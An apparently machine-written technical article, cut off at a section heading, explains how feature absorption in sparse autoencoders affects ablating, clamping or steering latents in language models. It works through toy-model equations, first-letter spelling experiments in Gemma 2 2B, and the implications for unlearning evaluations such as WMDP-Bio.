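# Ablating or Steering a Broad Sparse-Autoencoder Latent When Narrower Latents Carry Some of Its Cases

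## Sparse autoencoders, absorbed cases and the ways to edit a latent

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can label. Each part, called a latent, stays at zero on most text and becomes active on text about some subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers can also change a latent's value while the model runs, so they might be able to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour by finding the latent that represents it and turning that latent off.

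Switching off a broad latent can remove a concept only partially. Suppose someone finds a latent whose strongest examples all concern dangerous biology, switches it off, and asks the model a set of questions about pathogens. Some answers get worse and others don't change. One explanation is what researchers call feature absorption, in which a narrower latent, perhaps one for a particular virus, was active in place of the broad one on the unaffected questions and carried the general concept of dangerous biology along with its own.

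SAEs trained on large models can contain both broad and narrow latents for related content. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest SAE, they found one latent for violence, illegality and offensive content in general, and separate latents for bomb-making, for the chemical precursors of drugs and explosives, and for terrorists or states that acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The latents' labels don't show whether the broad latent stays active when a narrow one fires, which can affect whether an edit succeeds.

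### How the autoencoder works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all of the model's layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. The stream starts as an initial vector for the token. Each component of each layer then reads the stream and adds its output back, where all later components can use it.

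Most SAE research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the vector extends along that direction. It also assumes that the model fits in far more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. A single number in the vector then means little by itself, so SAEs are used to recover the directions.

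It does so in two steps. Write $x$ for the residual stream at one token and one layer. The encoder computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. A latent fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero and is silent otherwise. The decoder then rebuilds the stream as a weighted sum, in which each latent contributes its own decoder direction $d_i$:

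$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. It also penalises the total activation of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. The average number of latents that fire on a token is the SAE's L0. L0 was below 300 in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, although the largest had about 34 million latents.

The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The difference, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the SAE error term, and it can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term. Researchers who edit a latent normally add the error term back, so that the model runs exactly as it would without the SAE until they change something. Editing a latent therefore doesn't change any part of a concept that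 is in the error term.

A latent's encoder vector and decoder direction are separate sets of numbers, and the equations don't require them to match. The encoder determines when the latent fires, and the decoder determines what it then adds to the stream. In one experiment in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used the encoders of biology latents to decide when to make an edit and the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents to make it. Because the two are separate, a latent can also have a decoder direction that closely matches "dangerous biology" and an encoder that misses much of it.

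### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs tend to have narrower latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described this as feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general punctuation latent. Someone who wants to edit the broad concept then has to find all the narrower latents, but these usually have recognisable labels, and they can see that the broad latent is missing.

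Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a form of splitting that is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. In the dictionary a human reader would want, two latents fire on "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. An SAE can instead use one, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent. The "starts with S" latent then fires on other words that start with S but not on "short". Training favours this because the SAE reconstructs the same vector with one fewer active latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

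The "starts with S" latent is the parent here and the "short" latent is the child. The word "short" is an absorbed case: the broad concept is present, the parent is silent, and another latent carries the concept. (Many papers call the units of an SAE "features". Chanin and colleagues keep that word for the concepts that the model itself represents, which a latent may track well, badly or not at all. The name "feature absorption" follows their usage.)

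Such a parent latent looks sound when someone reads its strongest examples. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the right tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Its strongest examples will all be S-words. Reading them checks specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) but not sensitivity (whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present). Templeton and colleagues graded specificity on roughly a thousand activations for each of several latents, and wrote that they had more trouble with sensitivity. For that they relied on basic checks, such as confirming that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

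Absorption is a failure of sensitivity, so an editor needs another way to tell where the concept is present. Researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. Tokens that the probe detects but the parent latent misses are only candidates for absorption, since the parent may have missed them for some other reason.

Absorption can also be partial, in which case the parent still fires, but weakly, and another latent supplies the rest of the direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires two things for full absorption: every main latent for the concept must be below $10^{-8}$, which is effectively zero, and some other latent must account for at least 40% of the activation's extent along the concept's direction. Edits that need the parent to fire can still affect partially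 absorbed cases.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for a parent and its children that collapse into one shared direction, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" all end up under "fruit". An SAE with this kind of absorption has lost its narrow latents, and its broad latent has no gaps, so results about it do not apply to the problem here.

### The edits

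To set latent $i$ to a chosen value $c$, a researcher adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the residual stream and leaves the other latents and the error term unchanged. Most edits in the literature are versions of this step that differ in the choice of $c$ and in the tokens on which they apply. The other two edits work on a direction $v$ and don't use any latent's activation.

| Edit | Residual stream after the edit | On a token where the latent is silent |
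|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$ | No change |
| Scaling by a factor $s$ | $x + (s - 1)\,f_i(x)\,d_i$ | No change |
| Active-only clamp to $c$ | $x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ if the latent fires, otherwise $x$ | No change |
| Unconditional clamp to $c$ | $x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ | Adds $c\,d_i$ |
| Adding a direction $v$ at strength $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha v$ | Adds $\alpha v$ |
| Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 | $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ | Removes everything along $v$ |

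Zero ablation switches a latent off by setting its activation to zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes it as subtracting each chosen latent's activation times its decoder direction. If a latent's activation is already zero, ablating it subtracts nothing and leaves the model's computation unchanged.

Farrell and colleagues mainly used the active-only clamp, which sets a latent to a fixed negative value wherever it fires and leaves it at zero elsewhere. A ReLU encoder never produces negative activations, so the clamp pushes the stream against the decoder direction, well beyond removing the latent's own contribution. They chose negative values because zero ablation had been ineffective at removing biology knowledge. They also tried multiplying activations by a negative factor, but found that the fixed clamp removed about as much knowledge with fewer side effects. Scaling also changes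 a latent only where it fires, since any multiple of zero is zero.

Templeton and colleagues used the unconditional clamp, on every input and at every token. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, in a conversation where the latent would otherwise have been silent. They usually worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the model tended to repeat one token without end. An unconditional clamp reaches tokens that the encoder misses, and for the same reason it disturbs harmless text that has nothing to do with the concept. (With $c$ at zero it is simply zero ablation again, and changes nothing where the latent is silent.)

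Adding a direction is close to the unconditional clamp. If $v$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\alpha$ equals $c$, the two edits are identical on tokens where the latent is inactive. Where it is active, the clamp replaces the existing activation, while addition adds to it. The direction need not come from an SAE. Templeton and colleagues also built one by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

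Direction removal is the only edit in the table that removes the concept's direction regardless of which latents wrote it, including any part carried by the error term. It requires an accurate $v$, and finding one usually takes labelled examples and a probe. It also removes a little of other directions in the stream, because they are only almost perpendicular to $v$.

Absorption and clamping both happen token by token. A parent latent that is inactive on the name of a virus may fire a few words later in the same question, and an active-only clamp will act there, so one absorbed token does not by itself prevent the edit from affecting the question.

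### Measuring what an edit removes

Much of the evidence on removal comes from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bioterrorism, viral vectors and enhanced pandemic pathogens, each with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A lower score after an edit means that less of the knowledge is available to the model.

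A model that an edit had completely broken would also score about 25%, so researchers also report a score on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general-knowledge test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, according to *ICCU* (2026). A drop in the MMLU score shows that the edit damaged more than its target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) concludes from its own comparisons that a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

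The usual alternative to SAE-based removal is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. One part of its training objective distorts activations on hazardous text, and another keeps them steady on ordinary Wikipedia text. RMU doesn't use latents, so gaps in a latent's firing cannot explain anything RMU fails to remove.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim that absorption undermines edits is that editing the parent latent leaves absorbed cases unchanged. For zero ablation, scaling and the active-only clamp, this follows from the equations on any token where the parent is inactive. It is generally false for the unconditional clamp at a nonzero value and for adding or removing a direction, because those edits change the stream whether or not the parent fires. Showing that the strong form explains why an answer survived an edit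 in a real model requires evidence that the model represented the broad concept in that case, that the parent was inactive on the tokens that mattered, and that some other latent carried the concept and affected the answer.

The weak form is only the claim that removal is incomplete when someone edits the parent latent alone. Test scores are enough to support it, but they don't identify the cause. The editor may have missed some pieces of a split concept or clamped the latent too mildly, or the concept may have survived in the error term. Karvonen and colleagues point out that zeroing latents removes a concept's influence completely only when the editor has found every latent that represents it, which is a reason to expect the weak form even without absorption. They add that steering a few important latents can be enough to change behaviour when a concept is spread over many, so a negative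 clamp may do well on a test despite large gaps in coverage. If the model still answers a WMDP-Bio question correctly after an edit, that supports the weak form, but it isn't evidence about the strong form until someone checks whether the parent latent fired on the question.

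## What theory predicts each edit does to an absorbed case

The effect of editing a parent latent on an absorbed case depends on how strongly the parent still fires on that case and how much of the parent direction the child latent writes instead. Chanin and colleagues' small mathematical model of absorption gives exact values for both. They used the model to prove that training favours absorption, and the same equations give how much of a concept each edit would leave behind.

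### Why training favours absorption

The model has two concepts, a parent and a child, represented in the residual stream by perpendicular unit vectors $u_P$ and $u_C$. The child never occurs without the parent, just as the word "short" never occurs without an initial S. The stream therefore contains neither concept with probability $p_{00}$, the parent alone ($u_P$) with probability $p_{10}$, or both ($u_P + u_C$) with probability $p_{11}$.

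The SAE has one latent for each concept and no constant terms. A single number $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

$$w_P = u_P - \delta u_C \qquad w_C = u_C \qquad d_P = u_P \qquad d_C = u_C + \delta u_P$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent reads and writes only its own concept. Raising $\delta$ turns the parent's encoder vector partly away from the child's direction, so the parent latent fires less when the child is present. It also adds the same amount of the parent direction to the child's decoder, which compensates for the parent latent's weaker firing.

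The proof first shows that absorption does no harm to reconstruction. On the parent alone, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent stays silent, so the SAE outputs $u_P$. On both concepts together, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the output is

$$(1 - \delta)\,u_P + (u_C + \delta u_P) = u_P + u_C$$

On an input with neither concept, both latents are inactive and the output is zero. The SAE reconstructs all three inputs perfectly at every value of $\delta$, so the reconstruction penalty does not push training toward any particular value.

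The sparsity penalty does. It adds up the activations, which come to 1 on the parent alone and $2 - \delta$ on both concepts together. The expected cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

If the child ever occurs, raising $\delta$ lowers this cost, which is lowest at full absorption. Suppose the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so that $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$. Full absorption lowers the cost by one sixth, from $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ to 0.25, and leaves the parent latent inactive on a fifth of the inputs that contain its concept.

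The proof has a loophole. Under full absorption the child's decoder direction is about 41% longer than the others, so it writes more for the same activation. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that an SAE could always reduce its sparsity penalty by lengthening its decoder directions, and that fixing them at length 1 prevents this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, describe absorption under this restriction. The child latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$ times its original activation to write the same vector, where $c$ is the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's. In the example above, the sparsity penalty under full absorption becomes $0.05 \times 1.41 + 0.20$, or about 0.27, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

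The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only SAEs of this form, so they also trained SAEs on artificial data. The data contained four concepts with perpendicular directions in a space of 50 dimensions. One concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1, and the SAE had four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only alongside the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common concept's latent kept an accurate decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present. The decoder direction of the rarer concept's latent became a mixture of the two concepts' directions. The other two latents were as accurate as before.

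Absorption can also occur without a penalty on activations. Chanin and colleagues found it in a batch TopK SAE, which instead keeps only the strongest latents, up to a fixed average number per input. Using one latent where two would otherwise fire lets the SAE represent another concept within that limit, which improves its reconstruction.

### Partial absorption

The toy concepts always had strength 1, which is unrealistic. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent no longer went silent on every input that contained the child:

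| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent fires at | Child latent fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values match the mathematical model closely. With decoder directions of length 1, a child latent that fires at 1.27 implies a $\delta$ of about 0.78, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$. That leaves 0.22 of the parent direction for the parent latent to supply, which is the value in the table.

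Chanin and colleagues explain that a child latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in the parent feature's strength. The parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. Because activations are never negative, it can only add to the parent direction. If the child latent always wrote the full amount, it would write too much whenever the parent feature was weak, and the parent latent couldn't subtract the excess. This is probably why the child latent learned to write a share below 1 of the parent direction.

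### The edits under full absorption

The next table shows the effect of each edit on an input that contains both concepts, with $\delta = 1$. On this input, the parent latent is inactive and the child latent writes $u_P + u_C$. The entries are calculated from the model of Chanin and colleagues, who did not report them as results. The last column shows the same edit's effect on an input that contains neither concept.

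| Edit | Parent direction left | Child direction left | Parent direction on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of the parent latent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling the parent latent by any factor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active-only clamp of the parent latent to $-k$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconditional clamp of the parent latent to $-k$ | $1 - k$ | 1 | $-k$ |
| Adding $-\alpha u_P$ | $1 - \alpha$ | 1 | $-\alpha$ |
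| Removing the direction $u_P$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of the child latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the active-only clamp more negative doesn't help, because that clamp never applies to an absorbed case. The unconditional clamp reaches the absorbed case, and at $k = 1$ it cancels the parent direction exactly. But no single value is right for every input. Where the parent occurs alone, its latent already writes 1, and a clamp to $-1$ replaces that with $-1$ instead of cancelling it. At the toy model's frequencies, the clamp also disturbs 15 unrelated inputs for every absorbed case it reaches.

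Adding $-u_P$ works equally well on the parent alone and on the absorbed case, because both contain one unit of the parent direction. It has the same side effect on unrelated text.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both zero ablation and mean ablation, which sets a latent to its average value. On an absorbed case, mean ablation strengthens the parent direction it is meant to weaken. In the toy example, a fully absorbed parent latent fires at 1 on 20% of inputs, so its average is 0.2. The latent is silent on the absorbed case, so setting it to 0.2 raises the parent direction there from 1 to 1.2.

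Direction removal is the only edit in the table that removes the parent and keeps the child without affecting unrelated text. The result depends on knowing $u_P$ exactly. In this model, the parent latent's decoder direction is exactly $u_P$, so an editor could get the direction from that latent even though its encoder misses the absorbed cases.

Ablating the child latent removes the parent direction along with the child's own content. If the child represents a particular virus, the model loses whatever distinguishes that virus from others, including what it needs for harmless questions. The edit also does nothing where the parent occurs alone, so an editor would have to ablate the parent latent and every child that has absorbed part of it. The editor could instead subtract only the part of the child's output that lies along $u_P$, but this also requires an accurate $u_P$, and an editor who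 has one can remove that direction directly.

The contrast between ablation and edits along a direction also appears in *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAEs to study the personas an AI assistant adopts. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to. They steered along decoder directions instead, because other latents that carry the same behaviour do not block an added signal. Steering is a good way to find out what a latent can cause, but it gives weaker evidence about removal, because the strength needed to produce a behaviour is a poor guide to the opposing strength needed to cancel every source of it.

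### The edits under partial absorption

The results change considerably if the parent latent fires even weakly. The next table uses the same model with $\delta = 0.8$, close to the value in the toy experiment. On the absorbed case, the parent latent fires at 0.2 and the child latent writes the other 0.8 of the parent direction. For comparison, the last column shows an input that contains only the parent, where the parent latent fires at 1.

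| Edit | Parent direction left, absorbed case | Child direction left, absorbed case | Parent direction left, parent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the parent latent | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling the parent latent by −5 | −0.2 | 1 | −5 |
| Active-only clamp of the parent latent to −5 | −4.2 | 1 | −5 |
| Unconditional clamp of the parent latent to −5 | −4.2 | 1 | −5 |
| Adding $-5u_P$ | −4 | 1 | −4 |
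| Removing the direction $u_P$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of the child latent | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation removes only the fifth of the parent direction that the parent latent wrote. The active-only clamp pushes the stream far past zero, almost as far as it does without absorption, because its effect hardly depends on how strongly the latent fires, as long as it fires at all. Scaling does depend on activation strength, so the same factor of −5 has only a small effect on a weakly active latent. These differences suggest that a strong active-only clamp could work well on a mostly absorbed concept even when zero ablation of the same latent appeared to do almost nothing.

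An active-only clamp is also very sensitive to small differences between inputs. In the toy experiment, the parent latent fired at 0.12 when the parent had a strength of 0.90, and a clamp to −5 would have lowered the component along the parent direction to about −4.2. At a strength of 0.75, the latent was silent, so the clamp would have changed nothing. The same edit could therefore strongly suppress the broad concept in one question about a virus and leave it untouched in another question about the same virus, even though the model represents the concept almost equally strongly in both.

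Some encoders make the parent latent more likely to stay inactive. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU, a variant that sets every activation below a threshold to zero. If the threshold were 0.3, the parent latent in the table would not fire, and the 0.2 it should have contributed would end up in the SAE error term. An active-only clamp would then miss the case, even though the child latent had absorbed only 80% of the direction.

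### Concepts that overlap

Chanin and colleagues assume that concept directions are perpendicular, but those of related concepts in a language model probably overlap. Dorrell proves a more general result without this assumption. It applies to an ideal SAE, one whose encoder always finds the best activations, with decoder directions of length 1. If two latents' decoder directions meet at an angle $\theta$, the SAE can be optimal only if $-\cos\theta$ lies within the range of values that the second latent takes while the first is silent. Dorrell measures these values from the second latent's average and scales them so that silence is −1. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent fires, its only value while "dog" is silent is −1. This requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions would have to be identical.

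An ideal SAE therefore never contains a separate child latent that fires only alongside its parent. Absorption meets this condition by turning the broad latent into one for "dogs other than labradors". Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used to train the SAE, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A parent latent's gaps on ordinary web text may therefore differ from its gaps on specialised biology questions, and anyone editing the latent for such questions would need to check its gaps on them directly.

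Tang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on where training can get stuck. They prove that if an SAE can have one latent that fires for every breed of dog, it can also have one latent for Border Collies and another for the remaining breeds. They connect such patterns to solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. This helps explain why gaps persist even in carefully trained SAEs. However, the theorem covers which latents fire, not how much of a general "dog" direction the Border Collie latent writes.

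Overlap also makes direction removal less selective. If the parent and child directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the parent direction also removes the part of the child that lies along it, which reduces the child's length from 1 to 0.87. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues found that pushing the residual stream along a child's direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount as pushing it along the parent's own direction.

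The parent latent's decoder direction may not be accurate either. According to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), when an SAE has too few latents to give the child its own, the parent latent mixes in some of the child's direction because this lowers the average reconstruction error. In the paper's toy example, the child was present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, and the parent latent pointed about a quarter as much towards the child as towards the parent. Removing that direction from an input with both concepts would overshoot on the parent, leaving −0.18 of it, and would also remove 0.29 of the child.

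They call this problem hedging, and it is worse in narrow SAEs, while absorption is worse in wide ones. In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 latents and below, but some remained even at 65,536. An editor who chooses a narrow SAE to avoid gaps in the parent latent is therefore likely to get a less accurate parent direction. (SAEs with nested training, a proposed remedy for absorption, have the same trade-off.)

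### Children that sometimes occur alone

The proof also assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. In one of their absorption experiments, Chanin and colleagues had the child occur without the parent in 5% of its occurrences, and absorption became much weaker. On inputs with both concepts, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.3. Zero ablation of the parent latent would have removed about two thirds of the parent direction.

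Spelling meets the assumption exactly, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. The name of a virus doesn't always come with dangerous biology, because it also appears in vaccination records and school textbooks. The theory therefore predicts weaker absorption for the hazardous knowledge that safety researchers want to edit than for spelling, so parent latents should often still fire and active-only clamps should often still work. The prediction isn't firm, because absorption also depends on the sparsity penalty. With a heavy enough penalty, a parent latent in a toy model can stop firing entirely on inputs with both concepts, even if the child concept sometimes occurs alone.

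### From directions to behaviour

The tables show how much of a direction is left in the stream. They predict behaviour only if the rest of the model responds in proportion to that amount, and it may not. If a later layer needs only half a unit of the parent direction to recognise dangerous biology, then the 0.8 that zero ablation leaves under partial absorption works as well as the original amount. A component that ignores negative values would respond to −4.2 units of the parent direction as it does to zero, so a clamp that pushes the direction that far below zero would affect that component no more than removing the direction entirely.

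*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from a toy model. The matched latent's decoder pointed opposite to the concept, so steering made the output negative, and a final ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was exactly zero, although the edit had changed the SAE's reconstruction.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can have opposite effects on a model's output if later layers ignore the part that the directions share and respond only to the small part in which they differ. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects. So a child latent whose decoder contains some of the parent direction may or may not have the parent's effect. Testing this requires ablating that part and measuring the change in the output.

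### Later layers that counteract an edit

The calculations also stop at the edited layer, and later layers may partly undo the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in places. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest this helps explain why steering needs such extreme values. If the next layer treats an SAE edit the same way, both removing and adding a direction will have less effect than the tables predict. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so the size of the problem probably varies by model.

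According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), some components that seem unimportant in the intact model become causally important once the main circuit for a task is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this apparent repair can happen without any component reacting to the damage. It examined attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a simple linear rule, and all seven worked against the main signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes what these heads were opposing, so the output changes less than expected.

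Large models can also recover from steering during a response. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, when steered off topic, sometimes corrected itself and tried again while the steering continued. The researchers identified 26 latents associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced the self-correction rate on a new set of prompts by 30–45% from its original 5.0%. On the main prompts, the quality of first attempts stayed about the same.

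None of these forms of recovery depends on absorption. They can weaken an edit on inputs where the parent latent fired normally, and can also weaken direction removal. If a concept survives direction removal, recovery in later layers or an inaccurate direction is a more likely cause than the parent latent failing to fire.

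## Spelling experiments that trace an absorbed case

To show that a parent latent missed a case, researchers have to know that the concept was present. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because people can't disagree about whether "short" starts with S, as they can about whether a question concerns dangerous biology. They knew the right label for every token made up of English letters, so they could count every case in which a latent should have fired and didn't. Gemma 2 2B, the model they mainly studied, names the first letter accurately for both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer.

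### The prompt, the probe and the measure

Each prompt gives the model a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". The researchers took the residual stream at the "dog" token. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They then ran SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, on the same activations. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

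For each letter, the parent was the latent whose encoder vector best matched the probe. None of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probe. At a low L0, the parent latents rarely fired on tokens starting with other letters but missed many that started with their own. They caught most of these tokens at a high L0, but also fired on many that started with other letters.

To measure how much a latent contributes to the answer, the researchers compared the model's score for the correct letter with its average score for the other 25:

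$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

Here $g[l]$ is the model's raw output score, or logit, for letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. A latent's ablation effect is the change in $m$ when the researchers zero-ablate that latent alone. Averaging the wrong letters' scores can hide a switch to one confident wrong answer, so they also tried subtracting the highest wrong score instead. This gave only slightly higher absorption rates.

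### One word and two latents

In the layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. In the researchers' sample prompt, it fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short". The probe still detects an S in "short", and the model can still spell the word.

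Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on that word instead of latent 6510. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, against 0.52 for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction on "short" (5 × 0.12 = 0.60) as latent 6510 adds on other S-words (0.52).

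Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Because latent 1085 also writes whatever else the model represents about "short", the researchers tested whether its S component was responsible. They projected the probe direction out of the latent's decoder and repeated the ablation. This removed everything the latent wrote except its S component, and the effect vanished. The latent's effect on the answer therefore depended on the S component, although at a cosine of 0.12 that component accounts for about 1.4% of the squared length of the decoder direction.

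Switching off latent 6510 alone, scaling it, or clamping it only where it fires would not change the model's answer on "short". By the same arithmetic, clamping it at about −1.15 times its usual level, whether or not it fires, would cancel the S component that latent 1085 writes. An editor could also ablate latent 1085, but that would deal with only this word.

This case meets every requirement of the strong form of the claim, but it involves only one word at one early layer, and spelling is unusually easy to trace.

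Chanin and colleagues also edited parent latents across many tokens. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its average level on that letter's tokens. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the model switched substantially to the new letter on average, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150, where the parent latents were also better classifiers.

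Absorption probably explains part of this split but can't easily explain all of it. Raising the new letter's latent changes the residual stream whether or not the parent latent fires, so an absorbed token should contain both letters' directions, and its scores should move at least a little. The researchers broke the results down by letter but not by whether the parent latent had fired, so the share due to absorption is unknown.

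### How often absorption occurs

To go beyond single examples, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate based on ablation. For each letter they took these steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score of a probe trained on the chosen latents by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent, and sample 200 if there are more.
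3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on those tokens. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step avoids counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption. In one layer 0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". Adding latent 7657 raises the F1 score by about 0.08, so both count as main latents, and neither counts as absorbing the other's tokens. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspection, but the exact values matter little. They report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, for example, would work about as well as 1.0.

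They found absorption throughout the Gemma Scope SAEs that they could test, with no clear pattern by layer and large differences between letters. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as the proof about the sparsity penalty suggests. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. On Llama, it also occurred in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

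In a replication, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák (2026) measured how first-letter absorption varied with L0 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate was 1.0% at an L0 of 445 and 12.7% at an L0 of 22. Last-letter absorption followed a similar curve.

Chanin and colleagues believe their metric undercounts absorption. It requires one dominant latent, so it misses cases in which two or three latents absorb the feature together. It also requires the main latents to be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has by then copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so an ablation at the word has little effect whatever the SAE contains. The researchers expect absorption to continue in the later layers, where they have no causal test for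 it.

Some of these omissions matter more than others when planning an edit. A strong active-only clamp can still work under partial absorption, but it fails when several latents share the parent direction and the parent is inactive, just as it fails on "short".

### Measuring direction instead of effect

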